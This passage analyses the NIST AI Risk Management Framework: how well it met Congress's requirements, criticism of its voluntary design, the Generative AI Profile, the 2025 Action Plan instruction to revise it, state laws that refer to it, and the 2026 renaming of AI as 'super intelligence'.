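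NIST based the framework's structure on its Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks, which also have a core of functions, categories and subcategories and let an organisation compare its current practice with a target. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony from 2023, Tabassi likened the AI framework to both because all three provide outcomes that help people discuss and manage risk. NIST also considered borrowing the Cybersecurity Framework's "implementation tiers", which describe how thoroughly an organisation manages its risks. It discussed tiers in the concept paper, left them out of the first draft and offered to restore them if commenters found them helpful, but version 1.0 does not include them.

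### Did NIST do what Congress required?

Version 1.0 clearly meets three of the six requirements in Section 5301. It aligns with international standards by taking or adapting its definitions of risk, reliability and safety from them. Using these definitions also largely meets the requirement to incorporate voluntary consensus standards, though most of the practical advice is in the Playbook. Version 1.0 also does not require anyone to use a particular product.

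NIST provided the required guidelines on developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks, but only in general terms. For example, the framework recommends that organisations evaluate privacy risk but does not specify which test to use. NIST acknowledged that experts had not yet agreed on reliable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It defined or described most of the terms Congress had listed, but not "ethics", and it used "verification" without defining it.

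The clearest gap in version 1.0 is the lack of case studies. It mentions hiring and fair housing as possible subjects for a profile, an application of the framework to one use, but does not work through either. In the second draft NIST wrote that outside contributions to its online resource centre could "eventually" include case studies. McClean told NIST that a few examples would be helpful, and doubted that profiles would be as useful because organisations differ so much. NIST could not have studied the finished framework in use before it existed, but it could have tried out a draft with a volunteer company. It was already starting a project on bias in credit decisions, which Tabassi described to Congress in September 2022, and that project might have supplied a case.

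### Criticism of the design

The framework is hard to enforce or verify. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper proposing stricter risk management for advanced, high-risk AI, points out that companies are free to ignore NIST's recommendations. It also notes that its own scope is narrower, since NIST wrote the framework for many types of AI system, including smaller and lower-impact ones. The paper credits NIST with helping to create a common language for risk management. Congress had required the framework to be voluntary, but NIST chose how to word the outcomes. One is that an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, so an employer whose software failed the test badly could achieve it by recording the failure. The safety outcome is stricter because the organisation must show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, but it sets that tolerance itself. NIST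 wrote in the first draft that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system. In version 1.0, it promised to work with others on ways to measure whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy.

Another objection is that NIST set no thresholds for acceptable risk. NIST answered that the right level depends on the use. This is convincing for ordinary products, since a mistake by a film recommender matters much less than one by a medical device. It is less convincing when other people bear the harm, as three research and policy groups had argued about the 2019 plan. McClean similarly warned in 2022 that a company that ranks AI risks alongside its other business risks will tend to protect its own assets before users or the public. Through its broad list of harms, NIST tells companies to consider those people, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

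McClean also found the list of characteristics confusing as a guide to risk, because it mixed risks, such as harm to someone's privacy, with ways of reducing them, such as transparency and security. An organisation can't easily compare a poor explanation with a danger to life and decide which to fix first. NIST left this problem largely unsolved, though in version 1.0 it gave the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death.

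The sharpest dispute about content concerned catastrophic risk. NIST's concept paper had discussed unlikely events with very serious consequences and the need to align "ever more powerful advanced AI systems", or make them act as people intend. The first draft had nothing comparable. In June 2022 Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed short pieces of guidance on catastrophic risk that NIST could put straight into version 1.0, in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They chose parts of the problem on which useful advice already seemed possible, because NIST wanted guidance that many organisations could adopt.

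Two months later, NIST added a rule to the second draft that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation has dealt with the risks. The timing suggests that Barrett and colleagues or others with similar concerns had some influence, but NIST did not credit anyone. The rule survived into version 1.0, and even *Affirmative safety* notes it with approval. However, NIST did not explain what counts as catastrophic or how a developer would recognise such a risk before it was too late. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) tries to fill this gap. It advises developers of AI models with many uses to set thresholds for unacceptable risk that rule out any substantial probability of a catastrophe they have not adequately guarded against.

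## What has happened to the framework since 2023

NIST released version 1.0 about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The framework covers any AI system, but NIST wrote it when most organisations used AI to predict, classify or recommend, and it has little specific advice on systems that produce text, images or code. NIST later addressed these systems in a profile, a separate document that applies the framework to one technology or sector.

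### Executive Order 14110 and the Generative AI Profile

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. By NIST's account, the order required it to write guidelines and reports on generative AI, secure software development, synthetic content and international standards work. Six months later NIST released four drafts. It did not change the text of version 1.0 of the framework, although the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* describes the release as an update. NIST published the final Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024.

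The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Easier access to knowledge useful for such weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal information |
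| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources that training and running a model consume |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Worse results for some groups; outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Cheap production of misleading content, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
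| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material, and sexual images of people without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has checked properly |

For each risk, NIST suggests actions tied to the framework's subcategories. To deal with confabulation, for instance, an organisation working through Measure might check the sources and citations in a system's answers before and after release. Like the framework, the profile doesn't set acceptable levels of risk, such as how many false citations are too many.

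Other agencies could write profiles too. In January 2025, NIST's framework page described a State Department profile on AI and human rights. By June 2026, NIST had removed that description.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he called for a new AI plan and a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. Despite the rescission, NIST was still offering the Generative AI Profile in June 2026. The framework itself was more secure than the profile because Congress had required it by law. According to NIST, the fact sheet for Trump's January order cited a NIST plan for AI technical standards, apparently the one from 2019.

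### The instruction of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 policy actions. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST counted over 25 that name the agency; NIST (2026) reproduces many of them. One is for NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Version 1.0 has fewer such references than the instruction might suggest. One category under Govern concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk. Under one Measure subcategory, organisations assess the environmental impact of training and running a model. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) warns in its executive summary of "inequitable" outcomes and of harm to the planet. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, which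 the instruction doesn't mention.

One argument for the instruction is free speech, which the Action Plan says AI policy should protect. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, so a government framework that lists it as a risk might push companies, especially those that want government contracts, to suppress lawful opinions. Another argument is that NIST's framework is voluntary and needs users of all political views. A company can test whether its software works without taking a side on workforce diversity or climate policy.

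The strength of the case against the instruction depends partly on how broadly NIST reads it. Deleting a few phrases would do little damage, but removing the advice to compare results between groups would do a lot, because unequal error rates, like those NIST found in face recognition, are a technical fault whatever one thinks of diversity programmes. Congress also requires NIST by statute to define fairness and bias, and a White House plan can't repeal that requirement.

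The objection to the procedure holds even if the edits turn out to be small. NIST developed version 1.0 through public drafts and comments, whereas the White House decided what the revision should remove before any consultation on a new draft. In a comment for the Action Plan, PepsiCo had praised NIST's "rigorous, consensus-driven approach", according to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, a NIST presentation (Schlenoff, 2026). A later president could order the same subjects restored, and users would have to follow a document that changes with elections.

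The instruction leaves out better reasons to revise the framework. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI research and standards division, called governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" when organisations apply them to agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps without waiting for a person. An employer can write down in advance what its software for ranking applicants will do more easily than it can for an agent that chooses its own tools and may pass work to other agents. NIST has addressed agents mostly outside the framework. It started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and received about 400 responses to a request for information on agent security. Schlenoff said no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

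### Where the revision stands

Some websites describe a version 2.0 of the framework as already published. NIST's own material does not support this:

- On 27 March 2026, NIST listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among its future products.
- In June, NIST's framework page carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" and offered version 1.0 for download.
- In August, NIST's resource centre called a revised version "in progress".
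- In November, there was no revised framework among the news on NIST's *Super intelligence* page, the renamed home page for its AI work. This is weaker evidence, since the page shows only a few items.

Version 1.0 therefore appears to be still the current one, more than sixteen months after the instruction.

NIST is also extending the framework while revising it. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices when they use AI, but it is still at an early stage and not yet available to apply.

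### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

NIST can't require anyone to use the framework, but Colorado and Texas both wrote NIST's guidance into AI laws that reward those who follow it.

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending. It required organisations using such systems to have a risk management programme, and named the latest version of the AI RMF as one benchmark for judging it. A company that found and corrected its own violation could also defend itself against the state's attorney general by showing that it followed the framework or a recognised equivalent. Lawmakers later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, so the 2024 text shows how a law can reward use of the framework but may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

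The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intentionally built to discriminate unlawfully. Ignoring the Generative AI Profile is not itself an offence, but a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review can defend itself if it substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or another recognised framework.

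Because both laws refer to the latest version, NIST could change what they reward without a vote in either state. The 2025 instruction therefore matters more than it would for a purely voluntary document. Colorado's act was about discrimination, and a company could have relied on a version of the framework from which NIST had cut some of the advice on that subject.

The federal government has also opposed the state laws directly. In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that criticised Colorado's act and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

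Guidance can gain force without legislation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. That profile belongs to the Cybersecurity Framework, but the same reasoning applies to the AI RMF. If an AI system injures someone, a lawyer can ask why its owner skipped precautions that a well-known government document recommends.

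For federal agencies, a bill would go further. Representative Ted Lieu's draft of 3 March 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), is meant to "require Federal agencies to use" the framework. Its text takes a less direct route:

1. NIST would write standards, including minimum requirements, for AI systems that agencies or their contractors use. National security systems would be exempt.
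2. The standards would have to be consistent with the framework as far as practicable, and allow someone to check whether a system meets them.
3. When NIST judged a standard ready for wide use, it would send it to the Secretary of Commerce, who can make standards for federal computer systems compulsory.

The bill would require agencies to follow the new standards, while the framework's 72 outcomes would remain voluntary. Unlike the framework, the standards could serve as a basis for certification. The bill would affect private companies only through their government work.

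Congress has since moved towards much stronger measures for the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that tests advanced models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. This would be a change for NIST, which has never regulated AI. The Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

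### From AI to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

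The order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and other earlier documents unchanged. The order defines super intelligence using the 2020 Act's definition of artificial intelligence, so the two terms cover the same systems. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. A proposal alone does not change the law, and NIST must still maintain a framework for artificial intelligence under Section 5301.

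The new name is confusing because it was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. AI researchers generally use it for systems far more capable than people, but in a federal document it can now refer to software that ranks job applicants.

NIST announced that it was updating its communications, but the results so far are uneven. It gave its main AI page a new title and web address within a day, but the menu there still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" (NIST's *Super intelligence*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Other agencies have also adopted the term "super intelligence", including the bank regulator OCC (2026), which used it throughout a framework for examining how banks use the technology.

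New documents show the change most clearly. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning appeared in 2025 as NIST AI 100-2. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft of 9 November 2026, is numbered SP 2400-102 and discusses "SI systems". NIST (2026) called it a "NIST SI Report" in its announcement.

The AI RMF is numbered NIST AI 100-1, so a revised version could well get a new number and perhaps a new name, though NIST has announced neither. A new name might matter in court because the Colorado and Texas laws cite NIST's documents by title. Lieu's bill allows for a new name by defining the framework to include "any successor document". A judge would probably accept a renamed version as the latest one, and both state laws accept other recognised frameworks, but companies would rather not have to argue this in court.

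### Adoption and effect

NIST's evidence that organisations value the framework is mostly endorsements. Schlenoff quotes seven companies and trade associations that praised NIST's AI work in comments for the Action Plan. Three of them (IBM, PepsiCo and Schneider Electric) name the framework. IBM wanted the government to keep using it to influence the AI policies of allied countries, and Schneider Electric liked that companies can assess their own risks. NIST chose the quotations, and companies that might otherwise face binding rules have a reason to praise voluntary ones.

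The other figures measure interest in NIST more than use of the framework. NIST's AI Consortium, a research partnership, had over 280 member organisations and about 200 new applicants in mid-2026, and more than 1,700 people registered for a NIST webinar on AI standards in March 2026. Even a count of users would be a weak measure of adoption, because an organisation can truthfully say it uses the AI RMF after adopting only a handful of the 72 outcomes.

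NIST has not shown that using the framework reduces harm. In version 1.0, NIST left this question to "future NIST activities" and encouraged users to check whether their own risk management had improved (NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023)). Its 2026 presentations include no evaluation of the framework's effect on harm, although Schlenoff lists a report on how one might evaluate the impact of AI standards in general.

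A convincing study would be hard to do. Careful companies are more likely to adopt the framework, so a lower accident rate among adopters might reflect their caution rather than the framework's advice. Adopters could also look worse than they are, because a company that follows the framework's Measure function looks for failures and will probably record more of them. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by measuring results that don't depend on a company's own reports. In hiring, for example, they could send matched test applications to employers before and after those employers adopt the framework. They could then compare the change in how often men and women get interviews with the change at similar employers that never adopted it.
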